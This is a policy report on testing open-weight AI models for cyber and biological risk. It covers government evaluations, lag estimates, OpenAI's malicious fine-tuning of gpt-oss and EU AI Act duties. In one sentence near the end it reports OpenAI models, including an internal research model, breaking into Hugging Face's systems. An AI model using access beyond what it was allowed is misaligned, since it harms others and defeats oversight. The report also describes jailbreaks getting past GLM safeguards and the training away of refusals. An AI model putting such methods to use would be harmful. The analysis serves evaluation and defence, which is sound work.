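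The report also had a political purpose. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, roughly as one would expect given China's content rules. This matters to a newspaper or school choosing a model but has little bearing on the risk of cyber attacks.

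In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI tried to measure how far behind the model was. It used item response theory, a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

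OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference seems to come from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the public benchmarks DeepSeek reported but poorly on some it did not report, including a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Developers can train towards public tests, intentionally or not, so a government evaluation has some value even after the developer has released a model and published its own scores.

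CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag, about six months overall and four in cyber. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The later K3 assessment gives 24% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points don't mean much. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI tried, a big improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025.

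GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse depended on how the user asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit step by step. A competent attacker would presumably ask in the second way. CAISI did not test a version with the trained refusals removed. Removing them would probably have changed the exploit results little, since the model refused none of those tasks, but the biology results are less certain because GLM-5.2 refused some of the questions.

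Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It first gave the model to subscribers of its coding service. No American rule required the delay, and two weeks was still too short for CAISI, whose report came out almost three weeks after the weights.

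The extra work seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

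Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result for an open model in Irregular's tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The Japanese results appeared on October 30, 77 days after the launch.

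GLM-5.3 is the newest Chinese model in NIST's list of CAISI publications. The list includes no evaluation of Alibaba's Qwen models, although Alibaba is one of the main Chinese open-weight developers.

### What officials can do with a late result

Testing a model after its weights are published can't stop the release, but it can help people prepare. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes it to mean that the agencies no longer believe they can keep the ability to carry out such attacks from malicious users. Warnings are more useful when they draw on specific test results. The K3 assessment, for instance, suggests that small firms with neglected networks should worry sooner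 than banks.

Officials can also help defenders repair software. The trusted organisations that received Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If CAISI learns that an open model is particularly good at attacking browsers, it can tell browser makers to run the same model on their own code. Open weights help here because a small software project can use the model without applying for access.

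A government can decide not to use a model in its own agencies. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. The hijacking results are especially useful for this because a hijacked assistant harms the organisation that installed it. Restricting companies that host Chinese models would be a separate, broader measure.

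### How UK AISI measured the lag

Warnings and repairs take time, so it matters how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most cited estimate of the lag, four to seven months. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well.

It used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second test used cyber ranges, mainly ten runs of The Last Ones. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little less than seven months earlier.

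V4 Pro did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even then. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks. The headline figure describes the best open model on each kind of test. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. A model that stalls halfway may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan.

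The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The apparent trend rests on a handful of models, and the institute warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The method measures past lags, so it can show that an open model in June equalled a closed one from February, but not when an open model will equal the closed one from April.

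The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Their lower price may be a bigger reason to think they were underestimated. The institute gave models the same allowance of text on each run, but a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts won't help if one step is completely beyond the model, and 70 noisy attempts could alert a real company. But where success depends mostly on luck, the practical lag is shorter than the measured one.

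Models also improve more in a few months than they used to. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

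*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a newer estimate by Barry, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI. On that index, GLM-5.3, launched in August, scores about where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier, in January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers said GLM-5.3 had joined Mythos Preview in being able to build complete exploits by itself, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both could be right, since GLM-5.3 may have acquired the ability without being nearly as reliable as Mythos Preview. Epoch and UK AISI use different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

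### A timeline for defenders

A hypothetical example with assumed dates shows how the lag affects people trying to repair their systems. A closed model enters government review on day 0, reaches trusted partners on day 30 and goes on public sale on day 60. An equally capable open-weight model appears 120 to 210 days after the public release, roughly matching UK AISI's figure of four to seven months.

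The open model is then released between day 180 and day 270. Defenders among the trusted partners have had the closed model since day 30, so they get 150 to 240 days to find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equivalent model. This head start always equals the lag plus the 30 days between partner access and public release.

| Assumed lag after public release | Open model appears | Defenders' time from partner access |
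|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Day 270 | 240 days |
| 120 days | Day 180 | 150 days |
| 60 days | Day 120 | 90 days |
| 30 days | Day 90 | 60 days |
| 0 days | Day 60 | 30 days |
| 30 days ahead of public release | Day 30 | None |

The details of the review matter little to defenders while the lag is long, because a month more or less makes only a modest difference to someone who has 240 days. When the lag is close to zero, defenders get nearly all their time from the period of partner access, and many organisations need more than 30 days to install a fix even once it is written.

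The calculation assumes that open developers start catching up when the closed model is publicly released. This makes sense if they mostly catch up by distilling closed models, because they can't easily do that until the model is on sale. In that case, delaying the closed model's public release by a month also delays the open model by about a month, which gives defenders that extra time.

If Chinese laboratories mostly advance through their own research, the open model arrives when it is ready, whatever an American company does. Suppose it arrives on day 180. Delaying the American model's public release would then give defenders no extra time. If partners have to wait for the government review to finish, a longer review leaves them less time to work: 120 days after a 60-day review, compared with 150 after a 30-day one. The government could avoid this by letting a few defenders start on day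 0, alongside its own testers. If the open model were due on day 30, those defenders would have a month to work, while defenders who waited for either review to end would have no time.

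## Open-weight releases by American and European companies

American and European companies also publish weights, and US officials can ask an American company for early access much more easily than they can ask Moonshot or Z.ai. The company still decides how thoroughly to test its model and whether officials take part. OpenAI explained in unusual detail how it tested its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. Its account is a useful standard for judging four later releases: Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo.

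### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of open models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by counting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as harmful as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

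OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Such an attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI then acted as the attacker, using its own best training methods, and kept the resulting models private.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general tests of ability. The team then gave it specialist training in biology, using expert material and practice at searching the web, and in cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

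Before the release, OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on severe risks, and whether it was much more capable than models people could already download. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

To answer the first question, the researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model. For the second question, they used three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

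### What the altered models could do

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. It did worse than o3 on OpenAI's three other in-house biology tests. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though mostly by small margins.

Both the altered and the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the Chinese models on one test, which OpenAI built from 52 laboratory procedures that were not online. Biologists with doctorates inserted realistic mistakes, and the models had to find them. No model reached 36.4%, the score needed to rank among the top fifth of the human experts. OpenAI judged from several tests together that gpt-oss did not "significantly advance" open models in biology, although this test suggests otherwise.

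The specialist training made little difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, the altered model finished three percentage points behind o3. No model completed any of OpenAI's five simulated networks unaided. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original gpt-oss had never refused a task in the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to train away. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking.

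An attacker can also run the model repeatedly on the same task. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts would be practical when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would probably alert the owner of a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

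### Who checked the work

Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, the evaluator that also tested Mythos 5.1; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training and a one-hour session with the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the highly urgent ones. For example, it added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures and built the new test described above.

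OpenAI also published the three urgent recommendations that it rejected. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to use stronger supporting software in every test, because a model often does better when a program generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in some of the cyber tests and expected little benefit from repeating it in the rest. Most system cards don't let readers see such decisions.

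SecureBio also ran its own biology tests. On average the altered gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI made those comparisons itself and found both competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Without these two Chinese models, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance.

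OpenAI lists no government body among the reviewers for this work. The company had an agreement with the US institute by then, and officials may have seen the models without OpenAI mentioning it. Either way, OpenAI decided whether to publish them.

### The limits of the test

The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over the Chinese models. The researchers used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals but did not maliciously fine-tune them or, in OpenAI's own tests, give them web browsing. With the same treatment, they might have caught up, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing.

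Other limits of the tests could have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger. The training sets were fairly small, and the cyber examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone who did that, or who wrote better supporting software, might get more from the model than OpenAI did. The comparison with o3 also does not account for OpenAI's ability to monitor o3 after release, which it lacked for the open-weight model.

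The result is also a poor guide to newer models. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack. The researchers had warned that even small open models might eventually reach High, and had advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

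OpenAI later relied on the gpt-oss result when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the models fine-tuned to classify text by safety policy. Because it had added no biological or cyber data, OpenAI decided that its earlier worst-case assessment still applied. That seems reasonable for a close variant with less specialist training than OpenAI's own attack versions. It would be harder to justify for a variant with much more training in general computer work, because gpt-oss failed the cyber tests mostly from a lack of general competence.

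### Why a tester has to remove the safeguards

One of the biology tests consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and to search better, it scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%.

For an open model, the result of zero applies only to people who use the model without modifying it, whereas for a closed model it would at least reflect what most customers get. A government tester who reported that result would have told officials almost nothing about what the people they worry about most could do with the model.

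Removing a model's refusals reveals the knowledge it already contains. A determined attacker can also train it on new material, so a tester who only removes refusals may still underestimate the danger. OpenAI's results show that the importance of each step depends on the subject. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding web search. In cybersecurity, neither helped much, which OpenAI could only learn by testing.

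This kind of test can still miss something, as OpenAI's list of limits shows. It estimates the worst case using the methods known at the time, but the weights will be available for years, and attackers' methods will improve.

### How long safeguards last

OpenAI needed only mild adjustments to remove gpt-oss's refusals without making the model less capable. Most attackers would not have to make such adjustments themselves. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already altered many open models and shared "uncensored" versions publicly. Even if a safeguard stops 99 attackers out of 100, the remaining one can upload an altered model for the others to use.

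Casper and colleagues reported that attackers can train away even safeguards designed to survive tampering, perhaps for tens of dollars. A better safeguard that multiplied that cost by a thousand would raise it to tens of thousands of dollars, which would stop many amateurs but is a small part of the million-dollar budget OpenAI assumed. Attackers may not need to retrain a model at all, since Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts with simple techniques.

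Filtering the training data should last longer, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini that they had trained not to refuse. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability, and its training data included the full datasets. The two models did about equally well on biology questions, so halving the data had no clear effect. More thorough filtering has worked better in the research that Casper and colleagues reviewed.

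The same approach would be hard to use for cyber attacks. A biology model can be useful without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but a programmer has to know how software fails to write it well. If a developer filtered out everything an attacker might use, the model would probably be worse at writing software and repairing its flaws.

Built-in safeguards are still worth having because they stop casual misuse and protect ordinary users who never alter the model. But a government assessing the risk of a powerful open model should give them very little weight.

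### What the other developers have tested

Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have published safety tests of related models, but a good result for a hosted or smaller model doesn't necessarily apply to the weights the company later releases.

Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, its own assistant. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes tests under the same framework for an update that outside developers could also use through Meta's servers. Meta kept the weights of both models, so it could add filters or withdraw either one. It would have to judge the risk of Muse Spark Open, the family's open-weight version, without relying on those controls.

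Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets thresholds for severe risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model crosses one, Amazon says, the development team will apply appropriate safeguards. That promise is workable for a model on Amazon's servers, but if a model meant for open release crosses a threshold, the only dependable response may be to keep its weights private. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report evaluations under this framework of Nova 2.0 Lite, which customers use through Amazon's servers. The evaluations covered weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, but they cannot show whether Ergo, a separate model, is safe to publish.

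Amazon offered Ergo on its own cloud and as a download at launch, so outside testers had no equivalent of the 11 days that British and American officials had to examine Kimi K3 before its weights came out. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers who download or fine-tune Ergo are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding it themselves. This is sensible for a bank that runs Ergo on its own machines, but it has no effect on someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

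Nvidia describes testing Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a relative of Nemotron 3 Ultra, for harmful content in 13 categories. The model must score at least 95% overall, with no failures in the category on sexual content involving minors. Companies building chatbots need this information, but the tests measure how the model behaves as Nvidia ships it, the approach Wallace and colleagues criticised.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps once weights are public. For example, the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* from another firm, Superagent.sh, and published it in July 2026. Like CAISI's reports on Chinese models, such a study comes too late to influence the release.

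Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, The Next Web reported. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* had ranked Mistral last among the companies it rated and given failing grades to Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded Mistral's practices as a whole, so the grade is weak evidence about Large 4, though it is a reason to want more. Mistral also has duties under EU law that do not depend on the American framework.

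Of the five companies, only OpenAI had a CAISI agreement that was public by May 2026. Officials may still have tested some of the other models, through unannounced access or under newer agreements. But the public record does not show that a government body examined any of the five models before its weights were released.

### How close Ergo is to the closed models

Amazon built Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, mainly for programming and long tasks it carries out by itself. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and chips, admitted that it does not match the newest closed models but called it "close" (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*).

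How close depends very much on the test. The scores below come from Amazon's (2026) launch announcement. Amazon ran most of the tests itself and took some results from public leaderboards. The last column gives the best score among Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Benchmark | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-5.5 (older, closed) | Best current closed model |
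|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 3.7 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 3.0 | 47.3 | 76.4 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding test) | 65.4 | 39.4 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 30.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 65.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 15.8 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science) | 21.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
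| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own test) | 20.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 72.6 |

On DeepSWE, Ergo is one point behind Fable 5.2 and slightly ahead of both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5.2 scores more than three times as high as Ergo on Terminal-Bench Science, and the gap is about as wide on Amazon's test of very long tasks. Whether open models appear to have caught up or to be far behind therefore depends on the benchmark.

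Amazon also chose which tests to publish. Ergo comes first among the open models on all three of Amazon's own tests, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon says its own tests are more objective because it kept their data out of training. Those tests also draw on the kind of work Amazon does, which may suit a model Amazon built. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) cites an index by an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro also beats Ergo, 47 to 38.

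### Why coding scores do not settle the danger

None of the 12 benchmarks in Amazon's comparison tests whether a model can break into a computer system or help somebody make a weapon. Ergo could do well or badly in biology without affecting any of these scores.

The scores give some evidence about Ergo's ability to carry out cyber attacks. The original gpt-oss was bad at hacking largely because it was bad at long computer tasks, and Ergo is much better at those. Ergo also beats GPT-5.5 on all 12 benchmarks. UK AISI had named GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as models that exceeded the earlier trend in cyber capability. If hacking ability simply followed coding ability, Ergo would be a serious concern.

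A model that programs well may not be good at cyberattacks. Building a feature from a design document and turning a browser flaw into a working attack both require good programming, but the second also requires specialist knowledge, which the developer may not have trained into the model. Kimi K3, a strong model by open-weight standards, never managed the most serious browser attack in the official tests. Ergo's low score on very long tasks might mean that it would lose track of its progress in a large network. But a human attacker could give it one step at a time, and repeated attempts would be cheap at Amazon's price of $3 per million output tokens (pieces of words).

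Amazon's comparison also omits Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6, which a White House official mentioned as the standard for bringing open models into the framework. The coding scores are a good reason to run a worst-case cyber test on Ergo, but they don't adequately replace one.

### Whether companies publish weights to avoid review

A developer could, in principle, avoid the White House review by publishing its weights. Critics of the exemption have reason to worry about this incentive, but recent releases show little sign that it has influenced any developer so far.

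OpenAI published gpt-oss ten months before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and a year before officials wrote the exemption. The company said it did so partly to let people adapt the models and to help health services with tight budgets and private data. Nemotron 3 Ultra was available for outside testing by mid-July 2026, before the framework was finished.

Meta moved from a closed release to an open one. But when it launched Muse Spark in April, two months before the order, it already hoped to open-source later versions (Fortune, 2026). Meta had long published its models' weights, so keeping Muse Spark closed was a departure from its usual practice.

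Mistral released Large 4 after the exemption, but it has published weights since its first model in 2023. Mistral is also European, and the American framework is voluntary even for American companies.

That leaves Ergo, which came out about four months after the framework. Amazon probably needed longer than that to plan and train such a large model, but it could have decided to publish the weights at the last moment. The timing alone therefore doesn't rule out the exemption as a motive.

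Amazon says it released the model because customers want to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. DeSantis added that they wanted an American open model because of concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply. There is also independent evidence of demand for open-weight models. Databricks, a data company, reported that their share of the traffic through one of its services rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Millward. Amazon can also make money from a model it gives away, because it sells the computing power and designs the chips that many customers will use to run it.

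Amazon would also have gained little by avoiding the review. DeSantis concedes that Ergo is not as good as the newest closed models, so a closed version would probably not have counted as "state-of-the-art" and would also have fallen outside the framework. Even if officials had asked to see it, a short voluntary test would probably have hurt Amazon less than giving every competitor a copy.

Government action may have encouraged open releases indirectly, through customer demand. A business that lost access to Fable 5 because of the June export order, or read about it, might well prefer a model that nobody can switch off. DeSantis did not mention the order, but "continuity of supply" describes the same worry. In that case, developers would be publishing weights because customers asked for them to avoid the risk of a shutdown.

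The evidence of avoidance would be better if a company had planned a closed release of a state-of-the-art model and switched to an open one after August. None of these five releases fits that description. The incentive to avoid review will grow if an American company that already publishes weights catches up with the best closed models, because whether officials expected to see its model first would then depend on whether the release was open or closed.

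## The EU AI Act and US state laws

The White House framework is voluntary and exempts open models. The EU AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on developers of powerful models, mostly to assess risks and disclose the results, and publishing the weights removes few of these duties. None of these laws requires government permission before release, although the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the market afterwards.

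### What the EU asks of every open model

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its developer used more than 10^23 computing operations to train it. This threshold is low, corresponding to a model with about a billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the larger gpt-oss model.

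The EU AI Act covers models offered as free downloads. It applies once a company supplies a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission lists both downloads and cloud services as ways of placing a model on the market. The Act applies wherever the company is based, so a laboratory in Beijing or Seattle that uploads weights for Europeans to use has the same basic duties as one in Paris.

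The company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name is the "provider", and it has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. *Article 53* exempts providers of open-source models from the first two. Open-source providers based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

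To qualify, a provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider can't charge for it. Many open-weight licences would probably fail this test. Meta's, for example, has prohibited military use.

Even a developer that qualifies for the exemption avoids only some paperwork. The Act does not require safety testing for ordinary general-purpose models, so the exemption does not remove any testing requirement.

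### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act applies stricter rules to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The open-source exemption does not cover these models, but the American framework exempts even the most powerful open models.

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant articles, sets out four further duties for these providers. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

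A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which may matter because computing power is a crude measure of danger. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold amount. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model is newer and generally more capable, but its 2.1 million hours of processor time come to less than a third of the threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, if each chip averaged 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a typical rate for that hardware.

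OpenAI's unusually thorough tests of gpt-oss therefore probably exceeded what EU law required. A less careful company could publish a similar model with no safety tests, unless the Commission designated it.

People who modify an open model rarely take on any of these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uploads an "uncensored" copy of a powerful model would not have to test it or report on it under these rules.

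### What the Commission receives, and when

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into specific commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets its obligations.

Signatories promise to carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They write up the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

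The dates below are for a hypothetical signatory. On March 1, 2027, it decides on a training run that will exceed 10^25 operations, and it publishes the weights on September 1.

| Latest date | What the company owes the Commission |
|---|---|
| March 15 | Notice that the model will exceed the threshold |
| April 19 | Its safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces risks |
| September 1 | The Model Report, or an interim version |
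| September 22 | The full Model Report, if it sent an interim version |

*Article 52* of the Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows a model will reach the threshold. Under the Code, the company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then send it to the AI Office within five business days.

The AI Office would therefore know about this model more than five months before release but might not see the detailed test results until three weeks afterwards. The interim report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable. The full report adds the evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The company may delay the full report only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

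The Code gives developers of open and closed models the same deadline, even though a three-week delay costs much more with open weights.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta or Nvidia. If Amazon's Ergo exceeds the threshold, Amazon had to give the AI Office at least an interim report when it released the weights on December 1, 2026, and must submit the full report by December 22.

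### How the Code treats open weights

The Code does not ban open release, but it requires safeguards that suit the way a company distributes its model. The safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. Signatories must also compare the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to those it poses when testers draw out its full abilities. A report that relied on an open model's refusals would not serve the purpose of either requirement.

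These commitments could prevent an honest signatory from publishing the weights of a model that crosses the company's own risk limits. Even the best tamper-resistant safeguards take little effort to remove, so none might be good enough. The company could still offer the model through its servers with filters. The Code suggests this kind of staged release, in which the company holds back the weights at first.

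But the company sets the limits and decides whether its model has crossed them. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but the Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's agreement.

Two commitments become easier to meet once the weights are public. A signatory has to protect weights from theft only until it publishes them. It also has to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and a public download is one way to do this.

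Open weights make incident reporting harder. A signatory must report serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. Suppose an attacker causes such disruption by using the open version of Heron, the hypothetical model with a hidden ability to attack hospital equipment, to shut down a hospital network. Without logs, the developer may never learn that Heron was involved.

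The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports. They can also watch public forums, code repositories and known malware, but they would probably still miss an attacker who doesn't boast about the attack.

### Whether the AI Office can act before release

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. Access to source code could matter even when the weights are public, because a developer may keep the software behind the model private.

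Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market from the Act's scope. Apollo Research interprets this exclusion as covering everything before any kind of deployment, from early experiments to the last round of training. The exclusion casts doubt on the report by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

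The Act does, however, arguably leave room for review before release. It requires a provider to notify the Commission before release, so at least one duty applies while the model is still in development. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run and considers that the duties apply from then on, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025). Article 92 also sets no earliest date for an evaluation.

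The two positions are hard to reconcile, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Until then, the AI Office can ask for early access, and a company that wants good relations may well agree. A company that refused and was fined would have a reasonable argument on appeal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, says this raises the question of whether the Act covers models a company never releases. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it sometimes does. A model may already count as being on the market if the company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product it sells.

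The AI Office has its clearest opportunity for an early review when an open-weight developer releases a model in stages. Once Europeans can use the model through a server, it is on the EU market and the AI Office's powers apply, even if the weights are still private. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, twelve days after the powers began, and held back the weights for two weeks. If its coding service was open to Europeans, the AI Office could have demanded access during those two weeks.

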